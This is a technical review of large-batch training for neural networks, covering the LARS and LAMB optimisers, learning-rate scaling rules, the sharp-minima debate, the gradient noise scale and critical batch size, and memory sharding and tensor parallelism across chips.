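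*Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) had already reported a case in which a large batch reduced accuracy because the network learned less in the time allowed, not because it generalised worse. A version of AlexNet with batch normalisation lost 2.2 points of accuracy when the batch grew from 512 to 8,192. Worse generalisation should have widened the gap between test loss and training loss, but the gap was about the same as with a batch of 256.

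Shallue and colleagues list weaknesses in their own study. They chose the ranges of settings by hand, and the best of 100 runs does not show how easily anyone else would find such a run. With a fixed number of epochs, the range of settings that trained quickly narrowed as the batch grew, which alone would make large batches look harmful to a practitioner who tries only a few settings. In 2021 *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, a survey by He, Xue and colleagues, still described the generalisation gap as a matter of debate.

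### LARS: one learning rate per layer

Other researchers looked for an optimiser that could handle large batches. You, Gitman and Ginsburg had seen AlexNet fail at the high learning rates that large batches called for. They traced the failure to differences between layers in the ratio of weight size to gradient size, where size means the square root of the sum of squares. After one step, the ratio was 5.76 in the first layer and 1,345 in one of the last. SGD applies the same learning rate to both, so a rate high enough to change the later layer's weights by 1 percent would change the first layer's by more than twice their own size.

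Their optimiser, LARS (layer-wise adaptive rate scaling), computes a separate rate λ for each layer:

λ = c × ‖w‖ / (‖g‖ + β × ‖w‖)

w_new = w − γ × λ × (g + β × w)

Here w is the layer's weights, g is their gradient and ‖ ‖ means size. The global learning rate is γ, β sets how strongly the optimiser pulls the weights towards zero, and c is a constant, 0.001 in the experiments. If β is zero, each step changes the layer's weights by γ × c times their size, regardless of the gradient's size. At γ = 10, that is 1 percent per step. The full method also adds momentum.

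With a batch of 8,192, LARS raised AlexNet's accuracy from 44.8 to 58.2 percent, close to the 58.7 percent the model reached with a batch of 512. ResNet-50 scored 72.3 percent with a batch of 32,768 and 73.0 percent with 256. AlexNet with batch normalisation still lost 2.4 points at 32,768, but recovered nearly all of them when You, Gitman and Ginsburg doubled the number of epochs. This is consistent with diminishing returns, since the model could still reach about the same accuracy but had to process more data to do so.

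### LAMB and BERT in 76 minutes

LARS did badly on BERT, a language model with about 300 million parameters that Google had released in 2018. It fell below the target with a batch of 16,384 and broke down at 32,768. You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, therefore built the same idea on top of Adam instead of SGD. A step of their optimiser, LAMB, works as follows:

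1. For every parameter, compute Adam's ratio r = m/√v from the running averages of the gradient and its square.
2. For each layer, add the pull towards zero, giving u = r + β × w.
3. Scale u to length 1 and move the layer by η times its own size: w_new = w − η × ‖w‖ × u/‖u‖. In practice, upper and lower limits apply to the factor ‖w‖.

Adam's ratio determines how far each parameter in a layer moves relative to the others, and the layer's size determines how far the layer moves as a whole.

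Training the original BERT took a million steps with batches of 512 text sequences, and 81.4 hours on 16 of Google's TPU v3 chips. LAMB allowed You, Li and colleagues to train it with batches of 32,768, which took 15,625 steps and 101 minutes on 1,024 chips. The first nine tenths of BERT's training uses short sequences, which take less memory, so they could use batches of 65,536 for that part. This cut the total to 8,599 steps and 76 minutes, a 64-fold speedup over the original with 64 times as many chips.

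The 76-minute model scored 90.6 and the original 90.4 on a test of questions about short passages, which measures how far a model's answers overlap with the correct ones. A batch size of 131,072 in the first part of training brought no further speed-up. A year later, *Accelerated Large Batch Optimization of BERT Pretraining in 54 minutes* (2020) reported a follow-up to LAMB.

### The square-root rule for Adam

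Yang You, Jing Li and colleagues used fixed rules to set LAMB's learning rate and warm-up for each batch size, rather than retuning them. As the batch grew 64-fold, from 512 to 32,768, they raised the learning rate 8-fold, from 0.000625 to 0.005. The warm-up always lasted 3,125 steps, which was 1/320 of the longest run and 1/5 of the shortest.

The square-root rule suits Adam-type optimisers because they divide by √v, the typical size of recent batch gradients. If that size is mostly noise, a batch four times as large halves the noise and so halves √v, which doubles the consistent part of m/√v. Training now has a quarter as many steps, so each must make four times as much progress. The smaller √v already provides a factor of two, so the learning rate only has to double. SGD doesn't divide by √v, so its learning rate has to quadruple, as in the linear rule.

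The argument fails once the batch is so large that little noise remains. The ratio m/√v is then already close to 1 and cannot grow, so the learning rate would again have to rise in proportion to the batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) shows this shift from a square-root to a linear rule in a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of m. It also lists the rules that others have proposed for AdamW. Six different derivations give a square-root rule for the learning rate but disagree about the other settings.

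In practice the rule works only over a limited range. Dang and colleagues tested 216 combinations of rules on a small language model trained with AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser, starting from settings tuned for batches of 128,000 tokens. Square-root scaling worked best for batches of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. At one and two million, it was better to leave the learning rates alone and strengthen the pull towards zero. In an image task, the best single rule used the square root throughout. Square-root scaling is a sensible first guess for a moderate change of batch size, but it doesn't replace tuning.

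### Tuned standard optimisers do as well

LARS and LAMB had beaten standard optimisers in tests run by their own inventors. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with carefully tuned standard optimisers. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a batch size of 32,768, aiming for 75.9 percent accuracy in 2,512 steps. Over 50 runs each, LARS and Nesterov momentum, a 1983 variant of momentum, both had a median accuracy of 75.97 percent. LARS reached the target in 35 runs and Nesterov momentum in 34.

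Getting momentum to match LARS took many rounds of tuning and several details copied from the LARS code, such as which parameters to exempt from weight decay. LARS did best when the learning rate rose in a straight line during warm-up, while momentum did best when it rose slowly at first and then faster. Swapping the two schedules lowered LARS's score by 0.28 points and momentum's by 0.13. The optimisers were only tenths of a point apart, so giving both the same schedule would have been enough to determine which scored higher.

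On BERT, Adam came out ahead of LAMB's published scores:

| Batch size | Steps | LAMB | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |
| 65,536 | 7,818 | not reported | 90.46 |

You, Li and colleagues had reported that AdamW reached only 88.1 at a batch of 16,384 and gave no reasonable result in the 76-minute set-up. Nado and colleagues found two faults in the public BERT program behind that baseline. The learning rate jumped at the end of the warm-up, and Adam lacked its bias correction. Adam's running averages of the gradient (m) and its square (v) both start at zero, and v grows more slowly. After the first step, under the default settings, m holds 10 percent of the gradient and v only 0.1 percent of its square, so m/√v is about 3.2 instead of the corrected value of 1. If the gradient stays the same, the ratio is about 6.5 after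 ten steps. Without the correction, the first steps are therefore several times too long, just when training is most fragile. Nado and colleagues think these two repairs, along with the tuning, probably account for Adam's better scores.

Nado and colleagues' results show that standard optimisers can handle these batch sizes, which removes the main reason for thinking that large batches need layer-wise scaling. The results do not show that LARS and LAMB work badly, and Nado and colleagues do not claim that momentum is better than LARS, since more tuning would probably improve both. The results also do not show that batches can grow without limit, and Nado and colleagues think tuning only raises the batch size at which perfect scaling ends.

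Nado and colleagues tested whether LAMB needs less tuning by training on ImageNet with a generous 6,000 steps and a simple schedule. Momentum reached 76.7 percent accuracy and LARS 76.9, while Adam reached up to 76.4 and LAMB 76.3. When they applied LAMB to every parameter, including those of batch normalisation, it reached only 27.3 percent. This is only one task, but the inventors of LARS and LAMB had developed their optimisers on it.

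The batch size can still affect which optimiser is best. Dang and colleagues compared five optimisers on a small language model, retuning each at every batch size. SOAP did best with batches of 128,000 to one million tokens, but at two million Shampoo did best and SOAP came third. SOAP and Shampoo both treat a layer's weights as a matrix, whereas Adam adjusts each weight separately. The differences among the leading optimisers were small, at most about 0.02 in the loss, but they appeared even after the kind of tuning that had erased the lead of LARS and LAMB.

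### Sharpness in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still present Keskar's explanation as settled. *Hybrid Dual-Batch and Cyclic Progressive Learning for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) states that large batches often lead to sharp minima and so to lower accuracy. In a small experiment in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), the steepest curvature was 2.24 at the large-batch minimum and 0.19 at the small-batch one, and the large-batch network was 1.6 points less accurate. Such experiments show that sharpness and lower accuracy can occur together, but not whether one causes the other.

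The oldest objection is to how sharpness is measured. According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), critics showed in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers, whose output is u × v × x, gives the same output with u = 1 and v = 1 as with u = 10 and v = 0.1. But if v rises by 0.01, the output changes by 1 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second, so the squared error grows 100 times as much in the second. The paper proposes a measure of sharpness that such rescaling doesn't change.

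Evidence from better measures of sharpness is mixed on whether flatter minima perform better on new data. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large comparison from 2020 in which measures based on sharpness tracked performance on new data better than any others. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites work in which only one such measure, relative flatness, was a consistent predictor, and notes that most analyses cover only fully connected networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites experiments in which flatter minima did worse on new data, and calls flatness an incomplete explanation because it leaves out the amount of training data.

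Even if sharpness does matter, the batch size may not cause it. The 2025 paper on fine-tuning also cites a finding that sharpness depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. Keskar's team made the batch at least 19 times as large without changing the learning rate, so their sharp minima may be due as much to the unchanged rate as to the larger batch.

The dispute now matters much less for large language models, which read most of their text only once and so have little chance to memorise it. Their loss on training text is therefore nearly the same as on new text. Sharpness is now more important as an obstacle to fast learning. Dang and colleagues took a language model partway through training and raised its batch from 128,000 to two million tokens, using the square-root rule. Its loss was then higher than if they had kept the small batch. They repeated the switch but kept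 small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions in parameter space. Over the next 8 percent of training, this removed between 35 and 59.5 percent of the extra loss, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3 percent. Late in training, when the learning rate was falling, keeping small-batch updates in the sharp directions no longer helped.

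## 2018: a formula for how large a batch can usefully be

Shallue's team had to find the limits on batch size by trial and error. In December 2018, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, published a way to predict those limits. They wanted to know why an agent learning the video game Dota 2 could use batches of over a million observations, while image classifiers could use only thousands or tens of thousands of images. They explained the difference with the gradient noise scale, which compares how much the gradient varies between training examples with the size of the average gradient.

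A batch has to be large when different examples would move the parameters in different directions, just as an opinion poll has to be large when the candidates are nearly level. If 80 percent of voters favour one candidate, a small sample shows who is ahead, and asking more people adds little.

### The best step with a noisy gradient

The derivation shows how much one step can lower the loss when its gradient comes from a batch of B examples. It is easiest to follow for a model with one parameter, θ. Let G be the true gradient, h the curvature (how fast the gradient changes as θ changes), σ² the variance of the gradient across examples, and g the gradient of one batch.

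1. Approximate the loss near θ by a parabola. A step with learning rate η changes the loss from L(θ) to about L(θ) − ηGg + ½η²hg². The second term is the drop due to the slope, and the third is the part of that drop lost to curvature.
2. Average over all the batches that the sampler could draw. The average of g is G, and the average of g² is G² + σ²/B. The expected loss after the step is therefore L(θ) − ηG² + ½η²h(G² + σ²/B). Noise cancels out of the slope term, but it always makes the curvature term larger.
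3. Find the learning rate that makes this expected loss lowest. It is η_best = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where η_max = 1/h is the best rate for an exact gradient and B_noise = σ²/G².
4. Insert that rate into the expected loss. The gain from the step is then

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

Here ΔL_max = G²/(2h) is the gain from a step with the exact gradient, and B_noise is the noise scale. If the noise scale is 1,000, doubling the batch from 100 to 200 nearly doubles the gain per step, from 9 to 17 percent of the maximum. A batch of 1,000 gives 50 percent, and doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the gain only from 91 to 95 percent.

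The formula for η_best also helps explain the linear scaling rule that Facebook used on ImageNet. When B is far below the noise scale, the best learning rate is close to η_max × B/B_noise, which is proportional to the batch size. As B approaches the noise scale, the best rate rises more slowly, and it never exceeds η_max. McCandlish and colleagues found this levelling-off when they trained a classifier with SGD. A rate more than twice the best one raises the expected loss.

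### The full and the simple noise scale

In the one-parameter model, the curvature h cancels out of the noise scale. A real network has many directions in which its parameters can move, each with its own curvature, gradient and variance, and there the curvatures remain:

full noise scale = (h₁σ₁² + h₂σ₂² + …) / (h₁G₁² + h₂G₂² + …)

In matrix notation this is tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG). H is the Hessian, the matrix of all the curvatures, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. The Hessian of a large network is expensive to work with. If all directions had the same curvature, it would cancel again and leave the simple noise scale:

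simple noise scale = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / (G₁² + G₂² + …) = tr(Σ) / |G|²

McCandlish and colleagues call the assumption of equal curvature unrealistic, but they found that the two noise scales usually differed only by a small constant factor. In principle, they can differ greatly. Suppose a steep direction has a curvature of 100, a squared gradient of 1 and a variance of 10,000, while a flat direction has a curvature of 1, a squared gradient of 100 and a variance of 100. The simple noise scale is 10,100/101, or 100. The full noise scale is 1,000,100/200, or about 5,000, because it gives more weight to the steep direction, which has most of the noise.

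Data-parallel training provides the simple noise scale almost for free. The squared length of a batch gradient is, on average,

|G|² + tr(Σ)/B

so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns, |G|² and tr(Σ). The gradients before and after the all-reduce provide the two sizes, one chip's share and the whole batch. For example, suppose 8 chips process 32 examples each. If the squared length averages 5 before the all-reduce and 1.5 after it, the variance tr(Σ) is (5 − 1.5)/(1/32 − 1/256) = 128 and |G|² is 5 − 128/32 = 1. The noise scale is therefore 128 examples. Single measurements fluctuate a lot, so McCandlish and colleagues kept a running average of each quantity and divided one average by the other.

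Measuring the noise scale this way requires at least two chips, or two batches of different sizes. In *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) measured it from single examples, and found that a language model's normalisation layers alone predict the noise scale of the whole model well.

### Trading steps for data

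The gain formula covers one step, but it leads to a rule for a full training run. Suppose training with exact gradients would take S_min steps. With batches of B examples, each step gains less by a factor of 1 + B_noise/B, so the run needs that many times more steps:

S = S_min × (1 + B_noise/B)

The number of examples it processes is E = S × B, or

E = S_min × (B_noise + B)

With very small batches, E approaches its minimum, E_min = S_min × B_noise. Combining the two equations eliminates B:

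(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

If the noise scale changes during the run, the equation still holds for any fixed batch size, with B_noise replaced by its average over the S_min exact steps.

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min. They measure it by training at many batch sizes and fitting the curve, without using the noise scale. Their experiments test the theory's prediction that the critical batch size and the noise scale will be about equal.

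A run with a batch k times the critical size uses 1 + k times the minimum data and takes 1 + 1/k times the minimum number of steps. The table applies this to a run that takes at least 10 days, however many chips it uses, and that uses 1,000 chips when the batch is a tenth of the critical size. The table assumes that adding chips doesn't change the time per step.

| Batch size (k) | Data | Steps | Chips | Training time | Chip-days |
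|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum | 1,000 | 110 days | 110,000 |
| 1 × critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum | 10,000 | 20 days | 200,000 |
| 10 × critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum | 100,000 | 11 days | 1,100,000 |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes training 5.5 times as fast and 1.8 times as expensive. Another tenfold increase multiplies the cost by a further 5.5 but the speed by only a further 1.8.

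The tradeoff between data and steps changes gradually around the critical batch size, where the run uses twice the minimum of both. McCandlish and colleagues consider this a natural compromise, but a developer might reasonably use a larger batch to finish sooner, or a much smaller one to save money or data. Some later studies define the critical batch size as the one that requires 20 percent more data than the minimum. By this formula that means k = 0.2, so their critical batch sizes should be about a fifth of the original ones for the same run.

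### Experiments on eight tasks

For each task, McCandlish and colleagues trained at a wide range of batch sizes and searched for the best constant learning rate at each one, except on ImageNet, where the rate fell during training. They set a series of targets, such as training errors from 20 percent down to 0.4 percent for a classifier of house numbers. For each target and batch size, they recorded how many steps and examples the fastest run needed. Fitting the trade-off curve to these points gave the critical batch size for each target. They measured the noise scale in a single well-tuned run.

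The tasks covered three kinds of learning. Four were image classification: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Two involved generating data: an LSTM language model trained on the Billion Word set of news sentences, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, along with a "variational" version that adds random noise. In the last two, agents learned to play Dota 2 and a set of seven Atari video games through reinforcement learning, which means learning from the results of their own actions.

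The table shows averages over training, in images, tokens or game frames:

| Task | Simple noise scale | Critical batch size | Noise scale ÷ critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 900 | 200 | 4.5 |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 500 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 900 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | 30,000 | 15,000 | 2 |
| Autoencoder | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Variational autoencoder | 10 | 200 | 0.05 |
| Billion Word | 150,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 |
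| Atari | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 | above 1 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Dota 2, five against five | 24,000,000 | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | unknown |

McCandlish and colleagues report critical batch sizes from 20 for an autoencoder to over 10 million for five-a-side Dota.

The predicted shape of the trade-off curve closely fitted most of the tasks, across different models and optimisers, although some Atari games deviated from it at very small batch sizes. The noise scale was less accurate. It correctly separated tasks that need batches of tens of examples from those that need millions, but for a single task it could be 8 times too high or 20 times too low, which is too inaccurate for deciding how many chips to buy.

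On ImageNet, the noise scale rose from 2,000 to 100,000 in the main phase of training. This fits reports from other groups that fixed batches of up to 64,000 images worked without losing efficiency. McCandlish's team measured a critical batch size of only 15,000, and noted that they had not used newer techniques such as LARS.

The noise scale tended to be larger for harder tasks. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a post announcing the results, lists MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet in order of difficulty, then Atari Pong and the two versions of Dota. It concludes that parallel training could keep driving rapid AI progress. Difficulty is a matter of judgement, and the pattern is not perfect. CIFAR-10, which is not on the list, is generally harder than SVHN but had half its noise scale.

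### Where the prediction failed

The formula failed most clearly for the two autoencoders. Their noise scales were 2 and 10 images, but batches of 40 and 200 were still efficient. McCandlish and colleagues had expected generative models to have a lower noise scale than classifiers, because a model that reconstructs an entire image learns more from each one than a model that only names it. That accounts for the low noise scales, but they say they can't explain why the critical batch sizes were so much larger.

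Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, found the same pattern in 433 new training runs. The noise scale overestimated the critical batch size for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and underestimated it for both kinds of generative model they tested, language models and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which training needs 20 percent extra data. With the original cut-off, most of the gap for classifiers disappeared, as the trade-off formula would suggest, but the gap for generative models grew. Chance or poor tuning in 2018 is therefore an unlikely explanation for the pattern. Aach and colleagues suspect that unequal curvature is the cause.

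Dota 2 is the most striking example in the 2018 paper and also the least tested. In the one-against-one version, where two agents fight in part of the map, the critical batch size was ten times the noise scale. For the full game, with five players on each side, training at many batch sizes would have taken too much compute, so McCandlish and colleagues did not measure the critical batch size and report only the batch size that OpenAI's team was already using. This is a lower bound on the critical batch size if that batch was still efficient, and the measured noise scale of 24 million suggests that it was.

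OpenAI's team tested batch size on the full game a year later, in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Early in training, a batch of 983,000 time steps reached a fixed skill level about 2.5 times as fast as a batch of 123,000, using eight times as many machines. The team estimated that their final agent, which took two months to train with the larger batch, would have needed about five months with the smaller one.

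The team had hoped for a speed-up proportional to the batch size, but an eightfold increase gave a speed-up of only 2.5. By the trade-off formula, this implies a critical batch size of about 270,000 time steps, well below the larger batch. This estimate is probably too low, because the team lacked the resources to retune the learning rate for each batch size. Larger batches also helped more at higher skill levels, and the test ended long before the agent was strong, so it does not show how large a batch would have been efficient for most of the training.

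### Growth during training

The noise scale typically rose at least tenfold during a run, and the critical batch size rose with it. For the language model, the critical size was 700 tokens at the start and averaged 100,000 over the run. The definition of the noise scale suggests that this happens because the average gradient shrinks as the loss approaches a minimum, while the variance between examples stays about the same. OpenAI gives the example of an image classifier that first learns edges and textures, which appear in nearly every picture, so a few pictures are enough. Later it learns to recognise cats and dogs, and it needs many pictures to cover all the different kinds.

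The noise scale should depend little on the number of parameters, because adding parameters increases both the total variance and the squared gradient, and the noise scale is their ratio. McCandlish and colleagues tested this with LSTMs of three sizes. At the same loss, all three had about the same noise scale. The larger models ended with higher noise scales only because they reached a lower loss. Three sizes of one outdated design were weak evidence for a general claim, but Aach and colleagues found the same for image classifiers, diffusion models and language models, the largest with a billion parameters.

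However, the learning rate strongly affects the noise scale. While training the SVHN classifier, McCandlish and colleagues briefly cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size to a sixteenth of its value. The noise scale rose sixteenfold, then fell back when they restored the settings. They compare this ratio to a temperature. When it is low, the parameters settle closer to the minimum, where the average gradient is small compared with the noise. A learning rate that is too low therefore makes the noise scale look too large.

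On ImageNet, the noise scale reached hundreds of thousands and even millions late in training, after several tenfold cuts to the learning rate. Part of that rise came from the cuts rather than from the classifier having learned more. Such cuts cannot explain the growth on the tasks with a constant learning rate.

### Changing the batch size during a run

If the noise scale grows, a fixed batch size is too large at the start of training or too small at the end. McCandlish and colleagues worked out the best schedule by considering how many extra examples it takes to save a step. Enlarging the batch slightly saves steps but uses more examples, and by the formulas above each saved step takes B²/B_noise extra examples. If that number is 100 at one point in the run and 400 at another, saving more steps at the first point and fewer at the second reduces the total number of examples without adding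 steps. The best schedule therefore keeps B²/B_noise constant, which makes the batch size proportional to the square root of the noise scale. When the noise scale grows 100-fold, the batch should grow tenfold.

The predicted saving from growing the batch during training is small. For the SVHN classifier, the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps. In theory, this lowers the product in the trade-off equation from 1 to 0.96, so a run that balances time and compute would need 1.98 times the minimum data and steps instead of 2 times. In experiments the gains were modest but sometimes larger than predicted, especially with large batches. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that the growing batch may have acted as a warm-up, because they raised the learning rate along with it.

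### Which assumptions matter most

McCandlish and colleagues list six weaknesses in the theory, two of which seem minor. The derivation starts with a parabola that is only an approximation, but individual training steps are usually short enough for it to hold. The theory also covers only the training loss, not performance on new data. When they repeated the analysis with test data for the small image sets, the critical batch sizes were mostly unchanged, apart from a small dip at the very end of training.

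A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes each step is chosen to lower the loss as much as possible immediately, which is a poor way to train a network. When McCandlish and colleagues followed a nearly exact gradient and searched for the best step length each time, the loss fell quickly at first and then almost stopped falling. In ordinary training with a fixed learning rate, the average step was about twice as long as the best one. According to the parabola, a step of that length does not lower the loss, yet the networks kept learning. The researchers think this happens because curvature is unequal and the parameters swing back and forth in steep directions. The theory therefore does not describe how much progress a real step makes, but it can still predict how training speeds compare at different batch sizes. The main evidence for this is the good fit of the trade-off curve.

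Unequal curvature also makes the simple noise scale differ from the full one. On SVHN trained with SGD, the one task where McCandlish's team measured both, the full noise scale was closer to the critical batch size. Almost everyone since has used the simple one because it takes little compute to measure. Dang and colleagues point out that directions with different ratios of curvature to noise can favour different rules for scaling the batch, so a single number may be too crude.

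The trade-off formula also assumes a well-chosen learning rate at every batch size. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, show what happens otherwise in a simplified model with a parabolic loss. With a fixed learning rate, the loss in each direction falls only to a floor of

ησ² / (2B × (2 − ηh))

and further steps do not lower it. A small batch has a high floor, so it may never reach a target that a larger batch reaches easily. This may be why Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, who used one constant learning rate for all batch sizes, found language models that reached a low loss with less data when the batch was larger, which the trade-off formula rules out.

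The choice of optimiser may matter most for later use, though the list does not include it as a separate item. The derivation assumes plain SGD, whereas language models are usually trained with Adam. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling*, repeated the derivation for an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, as Adam roughly does. For batches that are not extremely large, they obtained the same gain formula and the same trade-off between steps and data, but with a different noise scale, which measures each parameter's gradient relative to its own noise. The best learning rate also behaves differently, peaking when the batch size equals the new noise scale and, by their formula, falling 20 percent by four times that size. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) likewise proposes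 separate noise scales for sign-based optimisers and for "spectral" ones, which treat each layer's weights as a matrix. The simple noise scale of 2018 therefore measures the wrong quantity for these optimisers, even if the trade-off curve still applies. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, raise the same objection, and on two language models they found noise scales several orders of magnitude below the batch sizes that still worked.

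A better optimiser can also raise the critical batch size. In Zhang's model, optimisers that correct for unequal curvature make faster progress per step but raise the noise floor. A larger batch lowers that floor, so these optimisers gain more from large batches than SGD does. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on real networks, where Adam and K-FAC, an optimiser that estimates curvature, had much larger critical batch sizes than SGD with momentum.

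## 2018 to 2024: splitting the model as well as the data

Plain data parallelism requires the whole model to fit on one chip, and by 2019 the largest language models no longer did. Adding chips also meant enlarging the batch, which saves few training steps once the batch exceeds the critical size. Engineers therefore began to split the model across chips as well as the data.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

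Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a paper from Microsoft, worked out where the memory goes. Large models usually train in mixed precision, which means that the chips do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but update the parameters in 32-bit ones. With Adam, every parameter takes up 16 bytes:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
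| Weight, 32-bit copy for the update | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient (m) | 4 |
| Running average of its square (v) | 4 |

The lower figure of 10 bytes in *How To Scale Your Model* covers only the 16-bit weight and Adam's two averages.

GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters. Its 16-bit weights take up 3 gigabytes, but training it requires at least 24 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter. Activations, the intermediate results that a chip keeps for the backward pass, take another 60 gigabytes for 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens. Storing only some of them and recomputing the rest cuts this to about 8 gigabytes but adds a third more computation. On GPUs with 32 gigabytes, plain data parallelism ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3 405B need 6.5 terabytes, the entire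 memory of 81 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

### Sharding the stored numbers

Under plain data parallelism, all the chips store the same 16 bytes per parameter. ZeRO removes the duplicates by giving each of N chips a different part, or shard, to store. The table shows its three stages for a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips:

| Divided among the chips | Bytes per parameter on each chip | Memory per chip | Numbers moved per parameter and step |
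|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 2 |
| Optimiser state | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB | 2 |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB | 2 |
| Optimiser state, gradients and weights | 16/N | 1.9 GB | 3 |

The first two stages add no traffic between chips. Halfway through the all-reduce, each chip holds the finished sum of one piece of the gradient, which it uses to update the matching piece of the weights. The chips then exchange the new weights instead of the gradient sums, which are the same size.

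Sharding the weights as well increases traffic by half, because the chips have to collect each layer's weights for the forward pass, delete them, and collect them again for the backward pass. *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's widely used version, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). FSDP divides the model into units of a few layers each, so a chip needs memory only for its own shards and the largest complete unit. The chips can start collecting the next unit's weights while they are still computing the current unit, because those weights don't depend on its result.

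Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that 1,024 GPUs could hold a trillion-parameter model, with 15.6 gigabytes on each GPU, although training it on them might take more than a year.

Sharding solves the memory problem but not the batch problem, since every chip still processes its own sequences. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, measured what happens when the number of GPUs grows and the batch doesn't. They used a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and a batch of 1,536 sequences. They compared full sharding with a set-up that divides the model itself among 96 GPUs, and estimated the time to train on 300 billion tokens:

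| GPUs | Full sharding: teraFLOP/s per GPU | Days | Divided model: teraFLOP/s per GPU | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 144 | 90 | 153 | 84 |
| 768 | 88 | 74 | 149 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 44 | 74 | 141 | 23 |

With full sharding, the last doubling of the number of GPUs saved no time. As GPUs were added, each one's share of the work fell from four sequences per step to one, but each still had to collect all the weights. Narayanan and colleagues note that they tested full sharding without model parallelism, and that combining the two might have scaled better.

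The same problem persists on newer hardware. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Endgame of FSDP Communication*, call full sharding the "workhorse" for training large models. They sped up its exchanges and saved about half a second per step on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This was 6.1 percent of the step time when each GPU processed 16,000 tokens and 3.1 percent at 32,000. Moving the weights took about the same time in both cases.

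### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, a paper from NVIDIA, showed how to do this for a Transformer with few exchanges. Half of each Transformer layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function f to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B:

output = f(XA) × B

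With two GPUs, the computation runs as follows:

1. Each GPU stores half of A's columns and the matching half of B's rows.
2. Both GPUs receive all of X. Each multiplies it by its own columns of A, which gives half the entries of XA, and applies f to them.
3. Each GPU multiplies its half by its own rows of B. The result has the full size of the output but contains only half of each sum.
4. An all-reduce adds the two results, and both GPUs then have the complete output.

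Cutting A by rows instead would leave each GPU with partial sums and require an extra exchange to add them before applying f, because f(a + b) is not f(a) + f(b). The other half of the layer, attention, consists of separate "heads" that different GPUs can compute independently. A layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

These all-reduces carry activations, so the traffic grows with the amount of text. According to Narayanan and colleagues, each of t GPUs moves this many numbers per layer:

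8 × tokens × h × (t − 1)/t

Here h is the hidden size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a hidden size of 12,288. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens and 8 GPUs, the formula gives 176 million numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, that is about 34 gigabytes over all the layers. The GPUs can't easily do other arithmetic during this communication, because the next operation needs the result.

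Tensor parallelism therefore works best inside a single server, where the links are fastest. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used it across two servers to train a 40-billion-parameter model, the GPUs ran at less than 5 percent of their peak speed. It was usually limited to 8 GPUs, the number in a typical server. *TorchTitan* (2024), a paper on the training software of that name, recommends the same limit.

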